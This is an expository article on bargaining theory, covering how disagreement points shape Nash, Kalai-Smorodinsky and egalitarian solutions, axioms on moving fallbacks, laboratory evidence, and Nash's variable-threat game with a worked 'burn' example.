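# Disagreement points and threats in bargaining and value aggregation

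## What is a disagreement point, and why does a bargain depend on it?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about parties who can all gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Typical cases are a buyer and a seller, an employer and a union, or two states negotiating over trade. The parties still receive something if the talks fail. The seller keeps the goods, for example, and the workers strike or look for other jobs. The disagreement point, or threat point, is the set of payoffs the parties receive without an agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that takes the possible agreements and the disagreement point and selects one agreement. Under most of the well-known rules, a party with a better disagreement payoff gets a better deal. Much of the theory therefore concerns these payoffs, since a party may improve its own, misreport it, or worsen the other side's.

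The modern theory goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the American mathematician John Nash asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of two people. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so both take the fallback as given. In 1953 he dropped this last assumption and let each side choose a threat.

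### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem between two people, Alice and Bob, has two parts. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs (x1, x2) that they can reach by agreeing, with Alice's payoff first. The disagreement point d = (d1, d2) gives what each receives if they do not agree. Demuynck (2026), in *Bargaining Solutions*, states the usual conditions that the feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, and that at least one point in it gives both people more than they receive at d.

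Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European goods during its accession. The possible agreements are the tariff rates. If the two sides disagree, the old tariff stays and the country does not join, and the disagreement point is the value of that whole outcome to each side. Kıbrıs also notes that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, while either can cause disagreement alone by refusing. This is why agreements are required to be individually rational, meaning that no party ends up below its disagreement payoff. A second common requirement is that the agreement lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither party can do better without the other doing worse.

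The model describes a negotiation only by its payoffs, so two negotiations with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point get the same solution, however different they are otherwise. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this feature, called welfarism. It matters a good deal for fallbacks, because the solution is the same whether Bob's fallback is low through bad luck or because Alice sabotaged it.

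The payoffs are utilities in Nash's sense, which represent one person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. If Bob faces a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac, his utility for the toss is the average of his utilities for the two cars. If a function u represents his preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Because the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, the numbers can't show whether Alice gains more than Bob. Nash set the zero point by assigning zero to the outcome without cooperation, but he left the unit arbitrary.

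Gambles also make the feasible set convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A couple who cannot agree on the park or the cinema can agree to toss a coin, which gives each of them an expected payoff halfway between their payoffs from the two outings.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

In the simplest cases d is an observable fact, such as the current tariff. d is harder to identify if each party still has choices to make after the talks fail. Suppose Alice and Bob can each cooperate or defect. Both get 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Alice could get 0 if she cooperates, but she gets at least 1 if she defects. Her maximin payoff, or security level, is the most she can guarantee whatever Bob does. It is therefore 1, and so is Bob's.

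The description of such a game does not by itself determine the disagreement point. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, lists three ways to derive one. The first uses the payoffs that the players can guarantee themselves. The second uses a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone, provided that some outside circumstance makes it the natural one to expect. The third uses the threats that rational players would choose. The first two methods both give (1,1) in the game above, but they often give different points. Narahari sets as an exercise a game in which both players get 5 if they coordinate on one option, 3 if they coordinate on the other, and 2 if they fail to coordinate. Each can guarantee an expected payoff of 2.75 by randomising, while one equilibrium gives each player 5 and another gives each 3.

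### The Nash product

Given a feasible set and a disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains:

(x1 − d1)(x2 − d2), with x1 ≥ d1 and x2 ≥ d2.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, can barter but have no money. Without a deal, each keeps his own things, worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack on their respective scales. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises to 24 and Jack's to 11, so their gains are 12 and 5, and the product of the gains is 60, the highest available. The two scales are arbitrary, so comparing the gains doesn't show who did better. Multiplying all of Jack's numbers by ten makes every product ten times larger, so the same trade still has the largest product. Adding a constant to his numbers changes his disagreement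 utility, d2, by the same amount, so his gains stay the same.

The case for the product rests on four conditions:

- Pareto optimality: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point treat the parties alike, so does the solution.
- Scale invariance: a change in the unit or zero point of someone's utility does not change the physical outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the old solution, with d unchanged, the solution stays the same.

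Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four axioms. The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the disagreement point d, from which gains are measured, becomes (0,0) and the point with the largest product of gains becomes (1,1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1,1) towards it would stay inside the convex feasible set and reach a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1,1). The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose frontier is the line x1 + x2 = 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the rule to choose (1,1) from the larger set, and independence requires it to choose the same point from the original set. Reversing the rescaling gives the Nash solution.

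Independence is the controversial condition. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) states the standard objection that removing options can shift bargaining power considerably, but a rule that satisfies independence cannot reflect the shift.

### Dividing 100 units

The role of d is easiest to see with transferable utility, where the parties can pay each other in something that both value equally, such as money. Only the total M and its division then matter. Bob receives M − x1, so the Nash product is

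(x1 − d1)(M − x1 − d2).

Its derivative with respect to x1 is M − 2x1 + d1 − d2. Setting this to zero gives

x1 = (M + d1 − d2)/2 and x2 = (M + d2 − d1)/2.

In other words, each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the surplus M − d1 − d2. Nash had already observed that bargainers who share a medium of exchange should make the same money profit. With M = 100, the formula gives the following divisions.

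| Disagreement point (Alice, Bob) | Surplus | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| (20, 0) | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| (0, −20) | 120 | 60 | 40 |

In the second row, Alice has found an outside option worth 20. In the third, her fallback is the same as at the start, but Bob would lose 20 if the talks failed. She gains 10 in both cases because the formula depends only on the difference d1 − d2, so raising her own fallback has the same effect on her outcome as lowering Bob's by the same amount. Narahari concludes that hurting the other player in the event of disagreement can improve a player's outcome when the two agree, and that rational players therefore have a reason to act antagonistically beforehand.

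If the parties fail to agree, the outside option is worth 20 to Alice, but Bob's loss is worth nothing to her. Both still improve her bargain equally because the parties expect to agree.

The exact equality depends on the equal split of the surplus. Kıbrıs describes weighted versions of the Nash solution, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents bargaining strength. If Alice's weight is three quarters, she receives her fallback plus three quarters of the surplus. She then gets 75 at (0,0), 80 at (20,0) and 90 at (0,−20), so lowering Bob's fallback is worth three times as much to her as raising her own. If her weight were below one half, raising her own fallback would be worth more to her than lowering Bob's.

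### Other solutions give the same answer

One might suspect that this dependence is a peculiarity of multiplying gains. The two best-known alternatives show otherwise.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from four axioms, replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. In Demuynck's version of that condition, if the feasible set grows while the best each party could hope for stays the same, neither party may end up worse off. The ideal point combines the highest payoff Alice could get while Bob receives at least d2 with the highest Bob could get while Alice receives at least d1. The solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from d to the ideal point, so both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

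At d = (20,0), Alice could get at most 100, with nothing for Bob, and Bob could get at most 80, since Alice would refuse less than 20. The line from (20,0) to (100,80) has a slope of 1 and meets the frontier x1 + x2 = 100 at (60,40). Kıbrıs mentions a variant that computes the best payoffs over all feasible outcomes, including those that the other party would refuse. If no payoff can be negative, the ideal point is then (100,100) and the division is about 55.6 for Alice and 44.4 for Bob, so Alice's fallback still raises her share, but by less.

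*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) introduced the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same gain over their disagreement payoffs. With x1 − 20 = x2 and a total of 100, the result is again (60,40).

The three solutions agree here because the frontier is a straight line along which Bob loses one unit for each unit Alice gains. Similarly, Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, report that all the previously proposed solutions for two-person strategic games coincide once the players can make side payments.

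Without transferable utility, the solutions give different divisions. Narahari takes an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson in which two players divide 30 million rupees and get nothing if they disagree. The first player's utility equals the money received, while the second player is risk-averse and has a utility equal to the square root of the money. The Nash solution gives them 20 and 10 million, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about 18.5 and 11.5 million. The egalitarian solution, applied without rescaling the utilities, gives 5 and 25 million, the only split that makes the two utilities equal. All three solutions start from d but measure the gains above it differently.

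The utilitarian solution is an exception. It maximises the sum of payoffs and ignores d, so it can leave a party below its disagreement payoff. It does not single out any division of the 100 units, since every division has the same sum.

### Why use bargaining to combine values?

Some writers treat a bargaining solution as a prediction of what negotiators will do. Others, as Kıbrıs explains, treat it as a recommendation that an impartial arbitrator might make. On the second reading, the parties need not negotiate, so they can be citizens whose interests a policy has to balance, or moral theories that a person is undecided between.

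Bargaining is attractive for this purpose because, unlike adding utilities, it needs no prior comparison of utilities between the parties. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* notes that classical utilitarianism assumes that a person with a higher utility number than another is in some sense happier. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Rachmilevitch (2012) explains that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not need such comparisons, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions do. In the rupee example, multiplying the second player's utility by the square root of 40, about 6.3, does not change that player's preferences. The Nash division stays at 20 and 10 million, but the egalitarian division moves from 5 and 25 million to 20 and 10 million.

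The egalitarian solution now matches Nash's, which is an instance of a general result. Narahari proves that one can always rescale the utilities so that the Nash solution both equalises the gains and maximises their sum. The Nash solution thus implies an exchange rate between the parties' utilities, derived from the bargaining problem rather than assumed. This rate depends on d. If the first player could fall back on 10 million, the Nash division would be about 23.3 and 6.7 million, and the factor of 6.3 would drop to about 5.2.

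Avoiding the comparison therefore requires a baseline. For a buyer and a seller, one can at least ask what would happen if they walked away. Moral theories have no such alternative to an agreement, so anyone who combines them by bargaining has to stipulate a baseline.

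## How do bargaining solutions respond when the disagreement point moves?

Bargaining solutions respond differently when the disagreement point d moves, so the choice of baseline matters more under some solutions than under others. Nash's axioms only partly address these responses. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example, concerns a change in the feasible set while d stays fixed. From the late 1980s, economists also studied the reverse case, in which only d changes.

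### Raising one party's fallback

*Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (Thomson, 1987) introduces the simplest condition, disagreement-point monotonicity. If one party's disagreement payoff rises and nothing else changes, that party should not end up worse off. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all satisfy this condition. Its strong form also requires that no other party gains. With two parties, this extra requirement changes nothing, because on the Pareto frontier one party can gain only if the other loses. With three or more parties, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can violate the strong form, but the egalitarian solution always satisfies it.

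An example shows how the Nash solution violates it. Alice, Bob and Carol have to divide a budget of 90 between a park and a road. Alice and Carol care only about the park, Bob cares only about the road, and each person's utility equals the amount spent on what they care about. If all three get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution spends 60 on the park and 30 on the road, since 60 × 60 × 30 is the largest available product. If Alice's fallback rises to 45, the solution spends about 71 on the park and 19 on the road. Carol gains about 11 even though her fallback hasn't changed. She would still get about 71 if her fallback had fallen by 5 at the same time. *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (Bossert, 1994) describes this as a transfer paradox, in which one party's fallback improves at another's expense, yet the first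 party loses or the second gains.

In this example, meeting the strong form, which looks like a modest fairness requirement, leaves Carol with less than she could have had without any loss to the others. The egalitarian solution initially gives each person a gain of 45. After Alice's fallback rises to 45, it gives her 67.5 and the other two 22.5 each. Spending on the park is then 67.5, so Carol could also have 67.5, and the solution can keep her at 22.5 only by excluding her from most of the park. The result still satisfies weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no alternative makes everyone better off.

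Bossert proposes a stronger condition on transfers of bargaining power. If Alice's fallback rises and Bob's falls, nobody else may gain more than Alice or lose more than Bob. For three or more parties, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies this condition along with continuity, individual rationality and weak Pareto optimality. The proof first shows that when one party's fallback rises, all the others must lose the same amount. If a rule gave Alice a larger gain over her fallback than it gave Bob over his, Carol's fallback could be raised until Alice had to give up more than Bob's entire gain. Bob would have to lose as much as Alice, which would leave him below his fallback and violate individual rationality, so the gains must be equal.

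The condition compares one person's gains with another's, so it is meaningful only if their utilities are comparable. Bossert accepts this and argues that arbitrators make such comparisons in practice, for instance when they judge that one group's loss is less serious than another's.

Even the weak form of monotonicity assumes that every party can veto the agreement. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analyse a legislature in which talks may break down after any round without a deal. If agreement must be unanimous, a member's equilibrium payoff rises with their disagreement value. If a smaller majority is enough, the payoff either falls or first rises and then falls as that value increases. According to a University of Nottingham summary, a member with a good fallback must be offered more to agree, so the others tend to form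 a majority without that member.

### Which changes in d leave the outcome the same?

For two parties, one can work out exactly which disagreement points lead to the same Nash outcome. Describe the frontier by a function f, so that Bob gets x2 = f(x1) when Alice gets x1. The Nash product is then

(x1 − d1)(f(x1) − d2).

At the maximum its derivative is zero, which gives f(x1) − d2 + (x1 − d1)f′(x1) = 0. Rearranged, this is

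(x2 − d2)/(x1 − d1) = −f′(x1).

The left side is the slope of the line from d to the outcome x, and the right side is minus the slope of the frontier at x. If Bob loses 2 units for each unit Alice gains at x, the line from d must rise by 2 units for each unit to the right. Every feasible point on that line below x satisfies the same equation, so d can move among those points without changing the outcome.

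With transferable utility, the frontier has a slope of −1 and the line from the disagreement point to the solution has a slope of 1, so lowering both fallbacks by the same amount doesn't change the solution. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 and each would lose 30 if talks broke down, they still get 50 each. Making a breakdown worse for both of them helps Alice only if Bob would lose more than she would.

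Without transferable utility, the rate at which the two fallbacks offset each other depends on the slope of the frontier at the solution. In Myerson's rupee example, the Nash solution gives the players 20 and 10 million rupees, where the frontier's slope is about −0.158. A rise of 1 million rupees in the first player's fallback therefore offsets a rise of about 0.158 in the second player's disagreement utility.

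At a corner, the frontier has no single slope, so a whole wedge of disagreement points gives the same Nash outcome. Suppose the feasible outcomes are those with 2x1 + x2 ≤ 12 and x1 + 2x2 ≤ 12, so the frontier has a corner at (4,4). The Nash solution chooses (4,4) when d is (0,0), (1,0) or (2,0), so raising Alice's fallback from 0 to 2 doesn't change her payoff. The egalitarian solution does respond, giving her about 4.33 and Bob about 3.33 when d is (1,0).

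*Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) strengthens monotonicity so that a player whose fallback improves must always get a strictly better outcome. For two players, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this condition together with independence of irrelevant alternatives and some standard requirements. The Nash solution satisfies independence, so it must fail strict monotonicity somewhere, as it does at the corner. A rule that satisfies both conditions therefore has to compare the players' utilities, which the Nash solution avoids.

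### Moving the fallback towards the agreement

Suppose that an arbitrator tosses a coin if Alice and Bob fail to agree. On heads they get their usual fallback, d, and on tails they get x, the outcome they would have agreed on without the arbitrator. Their new disagreement point is halfway between d and x. It seems odd for this to change their agreement, since the only outcome the arbitrator adds is the one they would have chosen anyway.

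*Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (Peters and van Damme, 1991) states this as a condition, usually called disagreement-point convexity. If a rule chooses x when the disagreement point is d, it must also choose x when the disagreement point moves anywhere on the straight line between d and x. The Nash solution satisfies the condition because moving d toward x keeps it on the line derived above. The egalitarian solution also satisfies it, since equal gains remain equal when both shrink by the same amount.

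The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome can change when the disagreement point d moves part of the way towards it, because moving d also moves the ideal point. In the rupee example, the solution gives the players about 18.5 and 11.5 million when both start from zero. If d moves halfway towards that outcome in utility terms, the first player's largest possible gain falls to about 60% of its previous size and the second player's to about 52%, so the outcome shifts towards the first player, to about 19.2 and 10.8 million.

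Peters and van Damme use convexity as the main axiom in a new characterisation of the Nash solution without independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who rejects independence might still accept that a chance of an arbitrator imposing the agreed outcome should not change that outcome. Peters and van Damme also give the first characterisation of the continuous Raiffa solution, which moves d gradually towards the ideal point, recalculating the ideal point along the way, until d reaches the frontier.

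### Bargaining before the fallback is known

Parties often negotiate before they know what they would get if talks failed, for example while a court case is pending. Suppose the court will choose between two disagreement points with equal probability. The parties can bargain now, or wait for the ruling and then bargain. If they bargain now, the disagreement point is the average of the two points, because that average gives the parties' expected payoffs if talks fail.

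Settling early is usually efficient. Waiting leads to one of two agreements, and the average of the two is feasible because the feasible set is convex. If the frontier curves between them, the average lies strictly below it, and some agreement today would make both parties better off than waiting. A given bargaining rule may not pick such an agreement. Disagreement-point concavity, the condition associated with *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990), requires that no party do worse by settling today than it expects to do by waiting.

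Under the egalitarian solution, both parties do at least as well by settling now as by waiting for a ruling that will set their fallbacks. Suppose two rulings are equally likely, and each party would gain g over its fallback under one and h under the other. By waiting, each expects its average fallback plus (g + h)/2. Those payoffs are feasible today and give both parties equal gains over their average fallbacks. The egalitarian solution picks the largest equal gains available, so settling today gives each party a gain of at least (g + h)/2.

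The Nash solution can fail the condition. In the rupee example, suppose a court will decide whether the second player receives nothing or 10 million if the talks fail, while the first player receives nothing in either case. After the ruling, the Nash division would be either 20 and 10 million or about 10.75 and 19.25 million. Waiting is therefore worth about 15.4 million to the first player and as much as a guaranteed 14.2 million to the second, who is risk-averse. If they settle today, the second player's fallback is a gamble worth only as much to that player as a guaranteed 2.5 million, which weakens the player's position. The Nash division today is about 16.1 and 13.9 million, so the second player prefers to wait. Both players would be better off dividing the money 15.5 and 14.5 million today than waiting, but that is not the Nash division.

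The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also fails concavity, because concavity implies convexity, which it violates. If one of the two possible fallbacks is x, the outcome the solution selects from the other fallback, then waiting leads to x under either ruling. Concavity then requires a settlement today that is at least as good as x for both parties. Since x is on the Pareto frontier, that settlement must be x, as convexity requires.

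| Condition on changes in d | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity, three or more parties | no | no | yes |
| Convexity | yes | no | yes |
| Concavity | no | no | yes |

Thomson and Chun's condition, combined with standard requirements, leads to the weighted egalitarian solutions, which fix the ratio of the parties' gains in advance and so again presuppose a common scale for their utilities. The Nash solution satisfies a weaker condition. If both possible outcomes lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier, the outcome moves in proportion to d, so waiting gives the same expected payoffs as settling. A companion paper, *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990), studies the Nash solution under this kind of uncertainty. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person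 bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterises a wider family, the linear solutions, which includes both the Nash and the egalitarian solution. Conditions about an uncertain fallback therefore do not by themselves settle the choice between these two.

With two parties and transferable utility, expected payoffs are the same whether the parties settle before or after they learn the disagreement point. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100, Bob's fallback is 0, and Alice's will be 0 or 20 with equal probability, then Alice expects 55 if they wait to learn her fallback. She also gets 55 if they settle now using her average fallback of 10.

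### How people respond in the laboratory

These results concern what a rule recommends. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested whether people's bargains change with d as the theory predicts. Subjects divided a sum of money with changing opponents. They knew the sum and both disagreement payoffs, which a computer drew at random for each round from between 5% and 45% of the sum. Some pairs played the Nash demand game, in which both people name an amount at the same time and receive it only if the two amounts add up to no more than the sum. Others exchanged offers freely until a deadline.

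When risk-neutral bargainers divide money, the theory predicts that a person's payoff rises by half a unit for each extra unit in their own fallback and falls by half a unit for each extra unit in their opponent's. Subjects responded about half as much, in both early and late rounds and with moderately different stakes. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) breaks the earlier result down by game. Each effect was about 0.2 in the demand game and about 0.3 in free bargaining. In free bargaining over 100 units, lowering the opponent's fallback by 20 therefore raised a person's payoff by about 6 units instead of the predicted 10.

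Risk aversion does not account for the weak response. Under the standard forms of risk aversion that Anbarci and Feltovich consider, the sizes of the two effects still add up to at least 1. Unequal bargaining strength, as in the weighted Nash solution, does not account for it either, because the sum is still exactly 1. Quantal-response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make them less often when they would lose more, fits the data only partly. A simple model in which people care about the other person's payoff as well as their own can explain the main results.

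The 2017 experiment suggests that bargainers are drawn to an equal split. In it, 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by encoding strings of letters for five minutes, at £0.15 per string, and then bargained over £10. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings, so in about a quarter of the pairs one person earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have lost money by splitting equally. The theory predicts that the own and opponent effects add up to 1. Among the pairs that agreed, they added up to the following values.

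| Bargaining procedure | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous demands | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Free offers for two minutes | 0.68 | 0.87 |

The last value is statistically compatible with full sensitivity. When neither fallback exceeded half, equal splits made up 54% of agreements under simultaneous demands and 42% under free offers, but only 5% and 8% when one did. The response is probably larger with free offers because coordination is easier. A person who makes a single blind demand risks getting only the fallback, and half is the safest guess about what the opponent will accept.

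Other experiments also found a weak response, to varying degrees. Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that subjects in an experiment by Fischer, Güth and Pull (2007) responded about three quarters as much as predicted. In a study by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), many pairs split the money equally even though this gave one person less than their fallback, but those subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the deal. Feltovich later compared earned and randomly assigned fallbacks and found that people were slightly but significantly more sensitive to the ones they had earned.

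The participants were mostly students bargaining over small sums, and in the 2017 experiment they could communicate only through their offers. Chance or effort determined their fallbacks. The results show that people exploit an existing advantage less than the theory predicts, but they provide no direct evidence on how people respond to threats, because nobody could lower an opponent's fallback on purpose.

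## What happens when each side can choose its own threat?

So far, the parties have taken their fallbacks as given. In the variable-threat game, which Nash described in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), each side chooses what it will do if the talks fail, so the disagreement point d depends on the players' decisions. A threat is a fallback action that a player chooses for its effect on the bargain, not because the player would want to carry it out.

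### The four stages

Alice and Bob know all the available actions and payoffs. They then play as follows.

1. Each chooses a threat without knowing the other's. A threat can be a single action or a lottery over several. It is binding, so a player must carry it out if they fail to agree.
2. They tell each other their threats. Both can now work out d, the expected payoffs if both carry out their threats.
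3. Each names a demand, the lowest payoff that he or she will accept, again without knowing the other's.
4. If some feasible outcome meets both demands, each player receives exactly what he or she demanded. Otherwise both carry out their threats and receive d.

Rational players choose their threats with the later bargaining in mind, so the analysis starts with the demands and works backwards.

### Selecting one pair of demands

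Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. If Bob demands 20, Alice's best demand is 80, and if she demands 80, his best demand is 20. The same is true of any other pair of positive demands that adds up to 100, such as 50 and 50, so the demand stage has many equilibria.

Nash narrowed them down by making the limits of the feasible set slightly uncertain, a step known as smoothing. Demands that add up to 100 or less still always succeed. Demands that add up to slightly more succeed with probability h, which falls smoothly towards zero as the excess grows. Alice now maximises her demand x1 times h, and Bob maximises his demand x2 times h.

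For example, let h be e^(−s²/50), where s is the excess over 100. Demands then succeed 61% of the time if they exceed the total by 5, and 14% of the time if they exceed it by 10. If Alice raises her demand slightly, she gets slightly more if the demands succeed, but she puts her whole demand at greater risk. Setting the derivative of x1·h to zero gives x1·s = 25, the point at which she stops raising her demand. Bob stops when x2·s = 25, so their demands are equal. Both ask for about 50.25, and they succeed 99.5% of the time. Demands close to 80 and 20 are no longer in equilibrium, because Alice has four times as much to lose from a failure and would lower her demand while Bob was still raising his.

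As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 50, which is the Nash bargaining solution. If d is (20,0), the players weigh their gains over d in the same way, and the demands approach the Nash solution of 60 and 40.

The general argument uses the point that maximizes h times the product of the gains. Neither player can do better there by changing only their own demand, so the point is an equilibrium. Since h is 1 throughout the feasible set and never more than 1 outside it, the product of the gains at this point is at least as large as at the Nash solution. As the uncertainty shrinks, the point must approach the feasible set, where only the Nash solution has a product that large, so it must also approach the Nash solution. Nash acknowledged that an irregular h can produce other equilibria, but the Nash solution is the only outcome that equilibria approach under every smoothing of the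 game.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) derives an equal split from a similar trade-off. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown.

### Choosing the threats

Once the demand stage has a single solution, the game can be summarised in two stages. The players first choose threats, then receive the Nash solution for the resulting disagreement point d (Abreu and Pearce, 2007, *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*).

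Although both players want an agreement, their interests in choosing threats are completely opposed. The final outcome lies on the Pareto frontier whatever they threaten, so a threat can only move it along the frontier, where one player gains what the other loses. On a straight stretch of the frontier, k·x1 + x2 = c, Bob loses k units for each unit that Alice gains. Maximising the Nash product in the same way as for the division of 100 units gives

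x1 = (c + k·d1 − d2)/(2k) and x2 = (c − k·d1 + d2)/2.

The threats affect both payoffs only through k·d1 − d2, so Alice tries to maximize this quantity and Bob tries to minimize it. Alice gains by switching to a different threat if the switch lowers Bob's disagreement payoff by more than k times the amount it lowers hers.

Choosing threats is thus a zero-sum game, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If both players can randomise, there is a number v such that Alice can guarantee that k·d1 − d2 is at least v, and Bob can guarantee that it is at most v. The strategies that give these guarantees are the optimal threats. If the solution lies on the straight stretch, Alice ends up with (c + v)/(2k) and Bob with (c − v)/2. With transferable utility, k is 1 and these payoffs are the coco value, which the next section covers.

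If the frontier is curved, k depends on where the outcome lies, so we cannot write down the zero-sum game in advance, but optimal threats still exist. For any fixed threat by Bob, the disagreement points that lead to Alice's best available outcome lie on a straight line, so a mixture of two of her best threats is also a best threat. Since the Nash solution is also continuous, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees a pair of threats that are best replies to each other.

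A player may have several optimal threats, but the final payoffs are unique. Suppose that A and B are optimal threats for Alice and Bob, and that A′ and B′ are another such pair. Alice cannot gain by switching from A to A′ while Bob keeps to B. She also cannot gain if Bob then switches from B to B′, his best reply to A′, so she gets no more from A′ and B′ than from A and B. The same argument with the two pairs swapped shows that she gets no less.

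### The burn game

In the game from the first section, Alice and Bob can each cooperate or defect. Suppose Alice can also burn, which gives her −1 and Bob −5 whatever he does. Utility is transferable, so k is 1, and mutual cooperation gives the largest total, 8. The table shows the payoffs, followed by Alice's payoff minus Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | (4,4): 0 | (0,5): −5 |
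| Alice defects | (5,0): 5 | (1,1): 0 |
| Alice burns | (−1,−5): 4 | (−1,−5): 4 |

Without the option to burn, both threaten to defect. Alice then guarantees a difference of at least 0, and Bob guarantees that it is no more than 0. The disagreement point is (1,1), and each player gets 8/2 = 4.

With the option to burn, Alice can guarantee a difference of 4. Bob can hold her to 4 by threatening to defect, so v is 4. Alice gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and Bob gets (8 − 4)/2 = 2. They still cooperate, but Bob now pays Alice 2. The result would be the same if Bob threatened to cooperate with any probability up to 80% and defect otherwise. If that probability were higher, Alice would do better by threatening to defect.

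Carrying out her threat to burn would leave Alice 2 worse off than mutual defection and Bob 6 worse off, and her gain from making the threat is half the difference. She would make the threat even if burning left her with −4.9, although the threat would then raise her payoff only to 4.05.

The result also depends on the payment. If the players could only choose among the outcomes in the table and lotteries over them, the frontier would have a corner at (4,4), and the Nash solution would select that corner whether the disagreement point was (1,1) or (−1,−5). Alice would gain from the threat only if burning left Bob with less than −16.

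### The same payoffs from axioms

Nash also derived these payoffs from axioms, without modelling the demands. He had outlined both derivations in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Duman and Trockel trace the "Nash program", the project of supporting cooperative solutions with explicit models of negotiation, to the passage introducing the two derivations in his 1953 paper.

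If each player has only one possible threat, d is fixed and the conditions from Nash's earlier theory select the Nash solution. Two further axioms extend the solution to games with many threats:

- Taking away some of a player's threats never raises that player's payoff.
- For each player, there is a way to limit both sides to a single threat without raising that player's payoff.

Let A and B be optimal threats for Alice and Bob. Removing all of Alice's threats except A cannot raise her payoff. We can then limit Bob to some single threat, also without raising her payoff. Since B is Bob's best reply to A, any other threat of his leaves Alice with at least as much as B does. In the original game, Alice therefore gets at least her payoff from A and B. By the same reasoning, Bob gets at least his. These payoffs lie on the Pareto frontier, so neither player can get more unless the other gets less,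 and both therefore get exactly these payoffs.

### What if nobody enforces the threat?

Alice gets 6 only if Bob believes she would burn. If the talks have failed and Bob is going to defect, burning gives her −1 and defecting gives her 1. Nash recognised that players generally do not want to carry out their threats for their own sake, so he assumed that some mechanism, in effect an umpire, would hold them to their threats as well as their agreement.

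Without such a mechanism, the option to burn does not help Alice in a single bargain. After a breakdown, defecting is her best action whatever Bob does, and it is Bob's best action too. Both therefore expect (1,1) if the talks fail, and they agree on (4,4). A contract that fined Alice more than 6 for failing to burn would make her threat credible, because burning would then be her best action.

Alice could also make the threat credible by giving up her other options, for instance by building a machine that burns automatically when the talks fail. This would raise her payoff from 4 to 6, which seems to contradict the axiom that taking away a player's threats never helps that player. The axiom is plausible only if players can already bind themselves to any threat, because an extra option then doesn't harm the player who has it.

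A threat can lack credibility without being malicious. In an example from Egwald Web Services, a couple can go together to a ball game, which is worth 1 to the man and 0 to the woman, or to the theatre, which is worth 0 to him and 1 to her. If each goes alone to their own favourite, he gets −0.6 and she gets −0.5. Going alone is the optimal threat for both, and the formula gives him 0.45 and her 0.55. They could get these payoffs from a lottery that picks the ball game 45% of the time. But if the talks failed, either of them would rather join the other than go alone.

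In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the moment came. Even a state that would fight may fail to convince its enemy. His earlier work on tactics, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), treats each side's moves as attempts to shape what the other expects.

In the burn game, a threat can help Alice even if she might not carry it out. Suppose both sides believe that after a breakdown Bob will defect, while Alice will burn with probability p and otherwise defect. The disagreement point is then (1 − 2p, 1 − 6p), and Alice's final payoff is 4 + 2p. A 25% chance that she will burn therefore raises her payoff from 4 to 4.5. This calculation does not explain why Alice would ever burn, and a rational Alice would not do so in a single bargain.

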